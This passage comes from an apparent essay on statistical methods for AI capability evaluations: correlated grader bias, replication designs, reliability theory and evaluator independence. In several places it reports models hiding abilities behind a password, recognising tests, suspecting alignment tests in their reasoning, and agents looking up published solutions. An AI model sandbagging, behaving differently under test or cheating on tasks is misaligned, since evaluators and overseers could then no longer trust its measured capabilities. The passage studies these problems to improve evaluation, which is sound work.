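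Ignoring the correlation can also make a difference between two AI systems look more certain than it is. If ten graders judge 100 pairs of replies, an analyst might count 1,000 independent votes, which is the same mistake as counting repeated runs as new items. In one set of tests by Hossain and colleagues, counting each vote separately gave a significant result in 79% of samples, compared with 52% when each pair was treated as one observation. In mathematics, the two analyses almost always agreed.

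### A leniency that survives the vote

*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when graders share a bias. In the study, 14 language models wrote feedback on 366 faulty programs by high-school students, then graded one another's feedback. Human experts had labelled the feedback from six of the models. Most of the graders passed more than 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback.

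The researchers compared several ways of estimating what share of each model's feedback was valid:

| Method | Largest error (points) | Human labels it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Worst single grader | 17.6 | none |
| Majority vote, original data | 14.8 | none |
| Majority vote, repaired data | 4.8 | none |
| Reject if at least 4 of 14 graders object, repaired data | 2.8 | some, to choose the number 4 |
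| Correct the graders' rates using five labelled models | 1.2 | all feedback from five models |

Leniency does not explain most of the first two errors. The worst single grader was far too harsh, estimating that 75.2% of one model's feedback was valid when the true figure was 92.8%. About 10% of the verdicts were also missing or unreadable, and the majority rule counted missing votes against the feedback. Repairing the data removed most of that error, but the leniency remained. A majority vote still caught only 19.2% of the invalid feedback, no better than a typical single grader.

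Letting four graders overrule ten is a sensible response to a panel that objects too rarely, and it raised the share of invalid feedback caught to 30.9%. But it can't help when nobody objects, and more than a quarter of the invalid feedback drew no objection from any of the 14 graders. The measured error of 2.8 points may also be too low, because the researchers chose the threshold using the same six labelled models they used to measure the error.

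The last method estimates each grader's habits. If a share $g$ of a model's feedback is valid, a grader who passes a share $v^+$ of valid feedback and catches a share $v^-$ of invalid feedback will pass

$$P = g\,v^+ + (1-g)(1-v^-)$$

Human labels for a few models provide estimates of $v^+$ and $v^-$, and the equation then gives $g$ for a new model. For example, if a grader passes 96% of valid feedback and 75% of invalid feedback, and passes 93% of a new model's feedback overall, then about 86% of that feedback is valid. If the grader had passed 94% overall, the estimate would be about 90%. A random error of one percentage point in the grader's pass rate changes the corrected score by almost five points, so the researchers had good reason to fit all 14 graders together.

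With no labelled models, this method had an error of 15.8 points. One labelled model was enough to match the best voting rule. With five, the error was 1.2 points, but this is less directly comparable with the voting rule's 2.8 points. Only one model remained for testing each time, so the 1.2 points is the average of six tests, while the 2.8 points is the largest error among six models. The improvement over voting is therefore probably smaller than it appears in the table.

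### Checks that come from outside the group

To detect a bias they share, evaluators need a reference without that bias, such as a corrected answer key. Correcting the key can change every evaluator's score at once, and evaluators who kept the model's answers can regrade them without rerunning the test. But the correction takes a lot of expert time. In the review of SWE-bench Pro, five engineers checked each of 286 tasks, and nobody on that team reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter had not flagged. AI tools reduce the work of finding errors, but they will miss some wrong answers if they share the errors of the original question writers or the tested models.

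Evaluators can also run the evaluation on something whose correct score they already know. Most simply, they can submit the reference solutions, which should score 100%, and empty answers, which should score zero. This takes almost no effort and finds broken software and scoring programs that give credit for nonsense. It would not have found the overly strict tests in SWE-bench Verified, because the reference fix passes tests written for it.

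A more demanding version uses a model trained to underperform. Suppose a developer trains a model to solve 60% of a set of tasks, then trains it to hide part of that ability unless the prompt contains a password. If nine evaluators without the password report an average of 48%, their shared bias for this model is 12 points. This test requires a training run and shows whether the evaluators' elicitation methods work on an artificially hidden ability. They might work better or worse on a model that developed its abilities, or its tendency to withhold them, through ordinary training.

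The obvious way to check automatic graders for a shared bias is to compare their grades with careful human labels on a sample of outputs. If 5% of the outputs pass every automatic grader but are rejected by humans, and there are no errors in the other direction, a sample of 200 estimates the bias with a standard error of 1.5 percentage points. In the Singapore study, labelling the outputs of five models took about 200 person-hours. The accuracy of the labels also depends on the labellers and the rubric, as the psychiatrists' ratings showed.

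Jain and colleagues suggest saving effort by labelling the outputs on which the graders disagree most. This would settle disputes efficiently, but it would leave out the outputs on which every grader makes the same mistake, so some of the labels have to come from outputs on which all the graders agree.

Corrections must also suit the model under test. In a case study of graders, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that a grading model overrates models weaker than itself, especially those from its own family, because it accepts wrong answers it would have given itself. It underrates stronger models. A correction based on last year's models could therefore be wrong for this year's. The study recommends checking each pairing of grader and model against known answers.

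Testing the same claim with a different method can expose errors caused by the first method, as the maintainers' review of SWE-bench Verified did. *9 Judges, 2 Votes*, a blog post by elmerdata on Kohli's study, describes an experiment by Yang Shu that added an outside check, such as running a program's tests, to a panel of graders. Accuracy rose by 10.4 to 23.3 points on cases where the panel was split and did not change on other cases. This would happen if the check counted as one more vote, since one vote can't overturn a unanimous panel. Outside evidence can correct errors that the whole panel shares only if it can overrule the panel.

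Designing a second method usually takes far more work than repeating the first, and the two may still share sources of error. For example, an exam and a simulated cyberattack could both fail to elicit the model's full capabilities or use the same grader.

The checks themselves can fail unnoticed. *Auditing the Audit* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) tried to test whether rewording benchmark questions changed two models' scores. For two of the five benchmarks, the reworded answer labels never reached the scoring program. The scores stayed the same because the questions had not changed, but this could have been mistaken for evidence that the benchmark was robust. While repairing this fault, the researchers introduced another, which they later found. This was a small case study, but it is a reason to confirm that a check can detect a deliberate error before trusting a result of "no bias".

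Pollsters can check their polls against the election result. The closest equivalent for AI evaluators is a model's later performance in real use. If evaluators agreed that a model could complete a certain kind of office work 80% of the time, a company could record how often its employees accept the results. This check can reveal errors that all the tests share, including those caused by a model behaving differently when it recognises a test. But it comes after the decision to release the model, and it requires records that developers and customers may not share. Users also choose tasks they expect to work, and they overlook some failures. For a dangerous ability that few people try to use, a year without incidents is weak evidence that the model lacks it, and waiting for clearer evidence would defeat the purpose of the evaluation.

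### What averaging can still do

Averaging still helps. In the example with two errors of 4 points each, going from one evaluator to nine lowers the typical error from 5.7 points to 4.2. That removes most of the individual error, and the first few evaluators provide most of the improvement. After that, an anchor will usually be a better use of money than a tenth evaluator.

Panels of graders show the same modest benefit. Kohli emphasises that the best single model did about as well as the panel or better, but identifying that model requires knowing the right answers. The average model in that panel was right on 67.5% of the sentence pairs, 4.5 percentage points below the majority vote. Hossain and colleagues found that the majority vote beat the average grader for nine of twelve combinations of panel and dataset, even though they counted ties as wrong. Someone who has several graders and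 no labels is usually better off using the majority vote than relying on one grader.

A ranking of models can also be correct even when all evaluators share a bias. If every evaluator's score is 10 points too low for every model, the differences between models are still correct. *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, in which backlist relays posts by Epoch AI, reports that correcting the benchmark raised scores across the board and left the rankings broadly similar. The faulty benchmark had therefore ranked the models' mathematical ability reasonably well, but it was a poor measure of how capable each model was.

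Comparing two models cancels a shared bias only if the bias is nearly equal for both. Suppose the shared error has a standard deviation of 4 points for each model. If the two errors have a correlation of 0.9, the difference between the models is typically off by 1.8 points. At a correlation of 0.5, it is typically off by 4 points, as much as each model's own score. Contamination could easily differ between developers who trained on different material, and Epoch AI discloses that OpenAI has exclusive access to part of FrontierMath.

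A bias can also preserve the ranking of models while distorting the gaps between their scores. If one model's outputs are valid 95% of the time and another's 85%, a grader that passes 96% of valid outputs and 75% of invalid ones will score the models at 95.0% and 92.9%. The better model still ranks first, but the gap has shrunk from 10 points to about 2, small enough that ordinary random error could reverse the order.

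Some decisions depend on how capable a model is, not on how it ranks against others. For example, a developer may have promised extra safeguards once a model can carry out a certain kind of attack. If every evaluator underestimates the model's score by 10 points, they may all wrongly report that it can't, even if they all correctly rank it above its predecessor.

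## Setting up a replication that can detect bias

If evaluators test a model separately and then publish, they often can't tell whether a gap between their scores comes from an error in one of the tests, a better scaffold or a different definition of success. They can usually find out if they plan the comparison beforehand. Suppose three evaluators, A, B and C, want to know how good a new model is at hacking.

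### Before the first run

Evaluators start by writing down a testable claim, such as "With 50 million tokens per task, and without looking up published solutions, the model can solve at least half of these 200 tasks." "The model is good at hacking" is too vague to test. OpenAI distinguishes between claims about what a model can do, which of two models is better, and whether a safeguard withstands attack. It recommends testing what a model can do with the strongest setup that a capable user would reasonably use, and comparing models using the same tasks, marking and budget. If the score is still rising when the budget runs out, OpenAI wants evaluators to report it as a lower bound.

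Evaluators should agree on the claim they are testing so that they don't mistake answers to different questions for disagreement. They should also agree beforehand on how to score doubtful successes. METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol varied more than twentyfold depending on the rule for handling cheating, so an evaluator who chooses the rule after seeing the results could choose the one that supports the conclusion they prefer.

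The next step is to fix the model version. NTI (2026), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, counts the system prompt, inference settings, scaffold, tools and safeguards as part of the tested system, along with the model. A, B and C record all of these, as well as the model identifier returned with each answer. They also send the same 50 questions on the first and last days of testing. A marked change in the answers would suggest that the developer had altered something, though similar answers wouldn't rule this out. Without these checks, one evaluator might test an updated model without anyone noticing, and the resulting difference would look like an evaluator-with-model term.

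### Two rounds of testing

In the first round, everyone runs A's code with A's settings, five times on each task. A gets 41%, B gets 42% and C gets 34%. If the within-item variance is 0.1, each score has a standard error of 1 point for these exact tasks, so chance can't explain C's result. Because the code is the same, the cause must be something about how C ran it, such as its computers or its connection to the model. OpenAI's request that evaluators run a baseline with Codex could provide the same check for its own models. A common baseline can't reveal a mistake in the shared code.

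In the second round, each evaluator uses the best method it can devise, and the scores are now 52% for A, 61% for B and 47% for C. This round can reveal house effects, evaluator-with-model terms and weak elicitation, none of which show up when everyone runs the same code. But it would have been hard to interpret without the baseline. If C had skipped the baseline, its 47% would have looked like the result of a weaker scaffold.

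NAAIMES recommends that evaluators comparing models always mark the outputs in the same way, but lets them adapt prompts and settings when they want to measure each model's best performance. The same rule suits A, B and C. Shared marking makes their scores comparable, but any mistake in it would bias all three sets of scores, so each evaluator should also mark a sample of the others' outputs with its own grader.

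NAAIMES also asks evaluators to record each change they make while tuning, the reason for it and its effect on the results. A and C can then see whether B reached 61% on its second prompt or its fortieth, and whether B tuned on the same tasks it reported results for.

### Opening the results together

The evaluators send their scores and logs to a coordinator before seeing anyone else's. Alternatively, each could publish a cryptographic hash of those files, a short code that is calculated from a file and changes if anyone edits it. Either method prevents herding, because nobody can move a score toward the others' or quietly repeat a run that gave a surprising answer. Comparing the published scores afterwards could only give weak evidence of herding.

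Then they compare logs, as the institutes did with GSM8K. C's logs show that its network blocked some downloads the agent needed. When C fixes this and reruns both rounds, its scores rise by 7 points. B's logs show that its agent found published solutions to several tasks online, which the claim ruled out. Without those successes, B's score falls from 61% to 57%.

Nobody would have found B's problem if the three evaluators had investigated only the suspiciously low baseline score. They should also read a random sample of the transcripts on which they all agree. If 5% of the agreed verdicts are wrong, a sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one wrong verdict, which a careful reader may notice.

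Finally, they publish the scores from before and after the corrections:

| | A | B | C | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common baseline, as submitted | 41 | 42 | 34 | 4.4 |
| Common baseline, corrected | 41 | 42 | 41 | 0.6 |
| Own method, as submitted | 52 | 61 | 47 | 7.1 |
| Own method, corrected | 52 | 57 | 54 | 2.5 |

The corrected scores are the better evidence about the model, and all three now support the claim. But the original scores better show how far off an evaluator can be when it works alone. If A tests another model next month with nobody to compare logs with, its error is likely to be closer to 7 points than to 2.5, and a reader who saw only the corrected scores would trust A's result too much.

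Other people also need enough detail to repeat the work. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry ministry (ISED), proposes sharing at least five things: the purpose of the measurement, the method, the model and its settings, the limits and uncertainty of the results, and any conflicts of interest. For a replication, the evaluators should also share item-level results, because two scores can match even when the model solved different tasks.

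### What measurement laboratories do

Laboratories that measure physical quantities, such as the amount of lead in drinking water, also get different results from the same material. ISO 5725, the international standard on the accuracy of measurement methods, separates two kinds of variation. Repeatability concerns results that one laboratory gets with the same operator and equipment over a short time. Reproducibility concerns results from different laboratories that all follow the same written method. If $s_r$ is the standard deviation within a laboratory and $s_L$ the standard deviation between laboratories, the reproducibility standard deviation is

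$$s_R = \sqrt{s_L^2 + s_r^2}$$

In the baseline round, $s_r$ was 1 point and the original scores gave an $s_R$ of 4.4. Two results should differ by less than 2.8 times the relevant standard deviation about 95% of the time. If A repeated its own test, the new score should be within about 3 points of the old one, but the score from another evaluator running the same code could differ from A's by 12 points. A single evaluator's published error bars usually cover only the smaller of these differences.

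These calculations show how much laboratories disagree, but not whether they are right. For that, laboratories use proficiency testing. An organiser sends each of them a sample whose value it knows, for instance water to which it has added a weighed amount of lead, and calculates

$$z = \frac{x - x_{\text{known}}}{\sigma_p}$$

Here $x$ is the laboratory's result and $\sigma_p$ is the spread that the organiser considers acceptable. Under ISO 13528, the standard on the statistics of these tests, a $z$ beyond 2 in either direction is a warning, and one beyond 3 calls for action. Comparing results with a known value allows the test to expose an error that every laboratory makes. Organisers may instead use the participants' consensus as the reference value, but the test then can't expose such an error.

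AI evaluators could run a similar test with a program in place of a model. The program would write out long reasoning and then give the correct answer to exactly 120 of 200 questions, so every evaluator should report 60%. This test could have exposed the answer-extraction and token-limit fault in Singapore's GSM8K pipeline without comparing scores with another evaluator. Testing elicitation requires a real model with a known hidden ability, because the program gives the same answers however good the prompts are.

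Elicitation also makes evaluating a model different from chemical testing, because a model's score depends heavily on the evaluator's effort, while the amount of lead in a bottle doesn't depend on the chemist's. If everyone followed a single written method, as ISO 5725 requires, their scores would agree more closely, but nobody would discover that a better method existed. A, B and C therefore need the second round as well as the first. They also have to watch for changes in the model, whereas the organiser of a water test can check beforehand that the bottles are alike and their contents stable.

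Laboratories tend to take extra care with samples they know are tests, and evaluators probably would too. Organisers can partly avoid this by disguising test samples as routine work. A program posing as a model would be easy to recognise if it always answered the same 120 questions correctly, so the organiser would have to vary which questions it got right.

### More items, runs, scaffolds or evaluators?

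Once the pipelines work, the evaluators have to decide how to spend the rest of their budget. They can use generalizability theory, which comes from educational and psychological testing, to split the variation in scores by source and then predict how reliable the scores would be with more samples from each source.

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, applied the theory to 30,859 agent runs on 22 benchmarks. For ranking models on one benchmark, with $n_i$ items and $n_a$ scaffolds, they define reliability as

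$$E\rho^2 = \frac{\sigma_M^2}{\sigma_M^2 + \dfrac{\sigma_{IM}^2}{n_i} + \dfrac{\sigma_{MA}^2}{n_a} + \dfrac{\sigma_e^2}{n_i n_a}}$$

The evaluators want to measure $\sigma_M^2$, the variance between models. The other terms are error. The term $\sigma_{IM}^2$ arises because some items suit some models better than others, $\sigma_{MA}^2$ arises because some scaffolds suit some models better than others, and $\sigma_e^2$ covers everything else. Reliability lies between 0 and 1 and equals the squared correlation between the measured scores and the scores the models would get on average over all similar items and scaffolds.

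Adding items shrinks the second and fourth terms in the denominator but doesn't change $\sigma_{MA}^2/n_a$. Hardy and colleagues estimate that even an infinite number of similar tasks would raise the reliability of the model rankings by at most 0.097, because each benchmark had results from so few scaffolds.

Reliability also depends on what is being ranked. It was between 0.935 and 0.994 for complete systems, each a model with its scaffold, and between 0.148 and 0.841 for the underlying models. The formula for systems treats a good fit between model and scaffold as part of the quality being measured, because someone buying a complete agent benefits from it, but the same fit counts as error when the aim is to find out which model is better.

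The exact figures for models are somewhat uncertain because the nine benchmarks in the main dataset had only two or three scaffolds each, and on a few of them hardly any models had results with more than one. The programming benchmark USACO had 13 models and 14 pairings of model and scaffold, so only one model can have had results with both scaffolds. One model provides very little evidence about how often scaffolds change a ranking, so the estimate for that benchmark must depend heavily on the prior. The general conclusion, that agent tests need more scaffolds before they need more tasks, doesn't depend on this one benchmark.

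Hardy and colleagues' formula has no separate terms for evaluators or repeated runs, but they are easy to add. If all evaluators use the same items, reliability becomes

$$E\rho^2 = \frac{\sigma_M^2}{\sigma_M^2 + \dfrac{\sigma_{MA}^2}{n_a} + \dfrac{\sigma_{ME}^2}{n_e} + \dfrac{\sigma_{IM}^2}{n_i} + \dfrac{\sigma_W^2}{n_i n_t}}$$

The term $\sigma_{ME}^2$ is the variance from anything an evaluator does, apart from the scaffold, that suits some models better than others. $n_e$ is the number of evaluators, $\sigma_W^2$ the within-item variance and $n_t$ the total number of runs per item. The table uses invented variances of 36 for models, 12 for the interaction of scaffold with model, 4 for evaluator with model, 800 for item with model and 1,000 within items, all in squared percentage points.

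| Design | Attempts per model | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| One evaluator, one scaffold, 200 items, one run | 200 | 0.59 |
| The same with two runs | 400 | 0.62 |
| The same with 400 items | 400 | 0.64 |
| Two evaluators with the same scaffold | 400 | 0.64 |
| One evaluator with two scaffolds | 400 | 0.69 |
| Two evaluators, each with its own scaffold | 400 | 0.71 |
| One evaluator, one scaffold, unlimited items | unlimited | 0.69 |

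With these variances, a second evaluator who copies the first one's scaffold improves the ranking no more than 200 extra items would. One evaluator using two scaffolds gets most of the benefit of a second evaluator without having to coordinate two organisations. But the formula covers only ordinary variation. The blocked downloads on C's network would have affected a second scaffold too, and C became suspicious only after seeing other evaluators' scores.

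Different variances would change the order, so the evaluators should first run a small pilot study to estimate them. If they care about the level of a score, they also need to add a term for house effects, $\sigma_H^2/n_e$. When every evaluator tests every model, house effects cancel out of a ranking, but not out of a claim that a model can solve at least half the tasks. With or without this term, the formula leaves out bias that all the evaluators share, so a test can have a reliability of 0.99 and still be wrong by the same amount for every model.

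Hardy and colleagues also found that spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one raised the projected reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75. This helps someone who wants to rank models across many kinds of agent work, but for A, B and C, adding customer-service tasks would only measure something other than hacking.

### How little three evaluators can show

The evaluators might also want to know how much house effects usually vary, so that readers can judge a score from an evaluator working alone. If house effects follow a normal distribution and $s$ is the standard deviation observed among $n$ evaluators, the 95% confidence interval for the true value runs from

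$$s\sqrt{\frac{n-1}{\chi^2_{0.975}}} \quad \text{to} \quad s\sqrt{\frac{n-1}{\chi^2_{0.025}}}$$

where the $\chi^2$ values come from a standard table with $n-1$ degrees of freedom.

| Evaluators | 95% interval, as a multiple of the estimate | If the estimate is 4 points |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 to 6.3 | 2 to 25 |
| 5 | 0.6 to 2.9 | 2 to 11 |
| 10 | 0.7 to 1.8 | 3 to 7 |
| 20 | 0.8 to 1.5 | 3 to 6 |

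If three evaluators produce an estimate of 4 points for house effects, the true effects could hardly matter or could be large enough to make any single score useless. With ten evaluators, the range is narrow enough for readers to use. ISO 5725 describes 8 to 15 laboratories as common in studies of a measurement method. Testing more models with the same three evaluators improves the estimates of their house effects but adds no information about a fourth evaluator.

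Small panels also make it useless to flag results as outliers when they lie more than two standard deviations from the average. An extreme result increases the standard deviation too, so none of $n$ results can lie more than $(n-1)/\sqrt{n}$ standard deviations from the average. This maximum is 1.15 for three evaluators and 1.79 for five, and it exceeds two only in panels of six or more. On GSM8K, Singapore's first score was 3.8 points below the three institutes' average. This was only 1.1 standard deviations, but it was many times the random error, so the institutes had good reason to investigate. A panel should therefore compare gaps with the random error, or with a limit set in advance, and not with the spread of its own results.

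### Access and freedom to publish

The procedure assumes that evaluators can test the model properly and report what they find. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies, and OpenAI promised to do something similar. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluation organisations, set out five conditions in response. Evaluators should be independent of the company and keep editorial control. Companies should embed several organisations and let them say where their conclusions differ. Evaluators should also publish their methods and findings, be protected from retaliation, and have the same access as senior staff who do comparable work.

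The condition about several organisations matters most for detecting bias. A company could satisfy the other four with one excellent evaluator, but nobody would then learn that evaluator's house effect. Even several evaluators would reveal little if they had to agree on a joint report before publishing.

Some of these promises have led to action. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, Anthropic has given the six researchers company laptops, office space and roughly the same tools as its own risk assessors. Anthropic has given up the right to block METR's publications. It can ask METR to remove a few kinds of information, such as customer data and details of a model's architecture, and METR can publicly dispute a removal without revealing the content. OpenAI announced its first embedded assessments in November.

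An evaluator's access affects which errors it can detect. OpenAI describes a test in which Apollo Research, an evaluation organisation, led GPT-5.5 to understand that high scores might block its release or lead to some of its abilities being removed. The model still answered correctly, so an evaluator with only the scores would have had no reason for concern. Apollo could also read the model's reasoning, and 52% of the samples contained at least moderate signs that the model suspected an alignment test, compared with none in the control condition. Several evaluators without access to the reasoning could have repeated the test and agreed perfectly, yet all would have missed the model's suspicion.

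Anthropic gives evaluators three levels of access, and METR is so far the only one with the highest. Evaluators at the middle level can publish without Anthropic's approval, but those at the lowest level need it. UA.News names SecureBio as an example of an evaluator at the lowest level. SecureBio writes that it publishes its own reports where disclosure is appropriate, and that developers have no authority to hide unfavourable findings. If Anthropic ever refused permission, the requirement would be hard to reconcile with that policy.

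A developer's right to refuse publication could bias the published results even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose five evaluators measure a dangerous ability and get 40, 44, 48, 52 and 56%. If the developer permits publication only of scores below 50%, readers will see three results that average 44%, while all five average 48%. The published scores will also agree more closely with each other than the full set does. Registering each evaluation before it starts would at least show readers that two results were missing.

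### Money, jobs and the AEF-1 standard

Many evaluators, even those with the right to publish, depend on the companies they test. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) notes that an assessor may rely on repeat contracts from one company, own shares in it or hope to work there later. The paper cites the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which audited Enron's accounts while earning millions in consulting fees from the company, and overlooked signs of fraud.

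Transluce's *Governance* says that the AI Evaluator Forum, which Transluce founded and chairs, published its own standard, AEF-1, in December 2025. AEF-1 covers access, conflicts of interest, control of the analysis, transparency and sensitive information, and evaluators attach a completed checklist to their reports. The standard prohibits organisational or financial control by the developer and requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts. SecureBio, which helped write AEF-1, sometimes asks companies to cover the cost of an assessment but never accepts money that depends on the result.

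In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that the Forum's twelve members are too closely tied to the AI industry for the public to regard them as independent. Wealthy investors in AI companies fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move between all three. He asks how people would react if investors in oil companies funded the organisations that check on those companies.

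People involved in the Forum responded by pointing Bak-Coleman to AEF-1. Five days after his first post, he set out what he considers the standard's loopholes in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026). The checklist covers whether staff on the evaluation "simultaneously work" for the developer or its direct competitors, but not a job they left last month or one they are negotiating. The scientific journal *PNAS* treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. In November 2026, METR's assessment of Anthropic included an evaluator who was discussing a job with Anthropic, and the checklist answer of "No" for simultaneous employment was still correct.

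Bak-Coleman's source for the job talks is apparently the disclosure section of METR's report, so METR did tell readers about them. AEF-1's general duty to disclose conflicts could also cover recent or future jobs. But a general duty lets evaluators decide for themselves what is relevant, and a specific question about the past four years would take almost no effort to add.

A second loophole is that AEF-1 bars control of an evaluator by the company under test but not by its rivals, although evaluators must disclose a rival's shareholding. Bak-Coleman's example is Goodfire, which received an investment from Anthropic in 2025 and became an embedded assessor for OpenAI in November 2026. He acknowledges that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. The example therefore shows only that the standard permits a risky arrangement.

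Neither post compares any evaluator's scores with anyone else's, so they give no evidence that these ties have changed a result. It also isn't obvious which way any bias would run. Someone hoping for a job at an AI company may prefer reassuring findings, while a charity that worries about catastrophe may prefer alarming ones. But Bak-Coleman's criticism matters for replication even if every member is honest. Organisations that share donors and hire from the same pool of people are likely to have similar assumptions and methods, which makes their errors more correlated. If so, a government institute or university group with other funding would add more information than a thirteenth member of the Forum.

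To test whether organisations with industry ties get consistently different results from those without them, several of each could test the same models and compare the two groups' average house effects. With three organisations in each group, this comparison could detect only a large difference.

Disclosure also can't solve a problem that Bak-Coleman raises. A company can stop inviting an evaluator whose findings it dislikes, and evaluators know this even if it isn't in any contract. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body that would accredit and fund evaluators, since companies now choose their own. If that body also assigned evaluators to models, it could reduce the pressure to please companies more than a longer disclosure form would. California has begun with standards for verification organisations and a registry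 of evaluators, but Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that evaluators still sign contracts with the companies whose products they test.

### Cost, secrecy and time

Three evaluators who each run 200 tasks five times in each of two rounds need 6,000 attempts, which cost $600,000 at $100 each. They can save money in the baseline round, which only has to reveal large faults. With 50 baseline tasks instead of 200, C's shortfall of 7.5 points against the average of A and B would still be about three standard errors, and the total would fall to 3,750 attempts. But a smaller baseline could miss a fault that affects only a few tasks. NAAIMES leaves open whether cheaper versions of evaluations count as good practice.

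Researchers may be scarcer than money. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that METR has struggled to hire enough of them. An evaluator who spends a month repeating somebody else's test can't spend it on a risk nobody has examined, so replication is most worthwhile where a wrong score could change a decision, such as whether a model needs additional safeguards.

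Secret test items are a harder problem. Sharing them widely may leak the questions into training data, but if evaluators share nothing, nobody else can check the items or compare results item by item. SecureBio partly addresses this by showing some tasks to collaborators and keeping a holdout set private. It regularly checks whether models do better on the other tasks than on the holdout set, which would be a sign of contamination. A second evaluator could replicate the results on the shared tasks, but it would have to write its own secret items to replicate the holdout results.

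SecureBio gives developers only summary statistics so that they can't train for specific tasks. That is sensible, but evaluators need item-level results from one another to find faults. They could exchange these results under an agreement that excludes the developer.

Pre-release testing leaves little time for these steps. SecureBio had four business days with Astra, which was too short for two rounds and a comparison of logs. But most of the work doesn't require the new model. Evaluators can agree on the claim, run the baseline and estimate one another's house effects beforehand, using public models. When they get access to the new model, they only need to run pipelines they have already checked. Scaffolds tuned on older models may suit the new one poorly, so the scores should count as lower bounds on its best performance. The evaluators can compare logs and publish corrections after the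 release, but that will be too late to affect the decision to release the model.

### When the original model is gone

Developers often replace a model before anyone has replicated its evaluation results, so a later evaluator may test the model's successor instead. Suppose the first evaluator found that the old model solved 40% of a set of tasks, and the second finds that the new model solves 60%. This doesn't show that the first evaluator was wrong, because the difference combines a real change in capability with the evaluators' house effects, any difference in shared bias, and random error.

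To separate these causes, the second evaluator needs to test the old model too:

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| First evaluator | 40 | – |
| Second evaluator | 45 | 60 |

The second evaluator scored the old model 5 points higher than the first evaluator did, and scored the two models 15 points apart. Only the 5-point gap is evidence about whether the original result was right. The 15-point gap measures progress only if the second evaluator's setup suits both models about equally well.

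METR followed this principle when it expanded its set of tasks and moved to different testing software. It retested models under the new setup so that a change in the measurement wouldn't look like a change in the models. This works only while the old models are available. Developers could help by keeping withdrawn versions accessible to evaluators. Evaluators can also include an open-weight model in every study, since anyone can store its files and run it again years later. If a later evaluator gets the same score for that model, differing house effects are less likely to explain other gaps between the two evaluators' results.

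A later evaluator can also regrade the old model's stored answers, though this won't reveal mistakes in the prompts or the scaffold.

Whether a new result contradicts an old one also depends on how the first evaluator worded the claim. "This version of the model solved 40% of these tasks with this scaffold" remains true however well its successor performs. The successor's score of 60% does refute "Language models can't solve most of these tasks", because that claim covers every model, including later ones.
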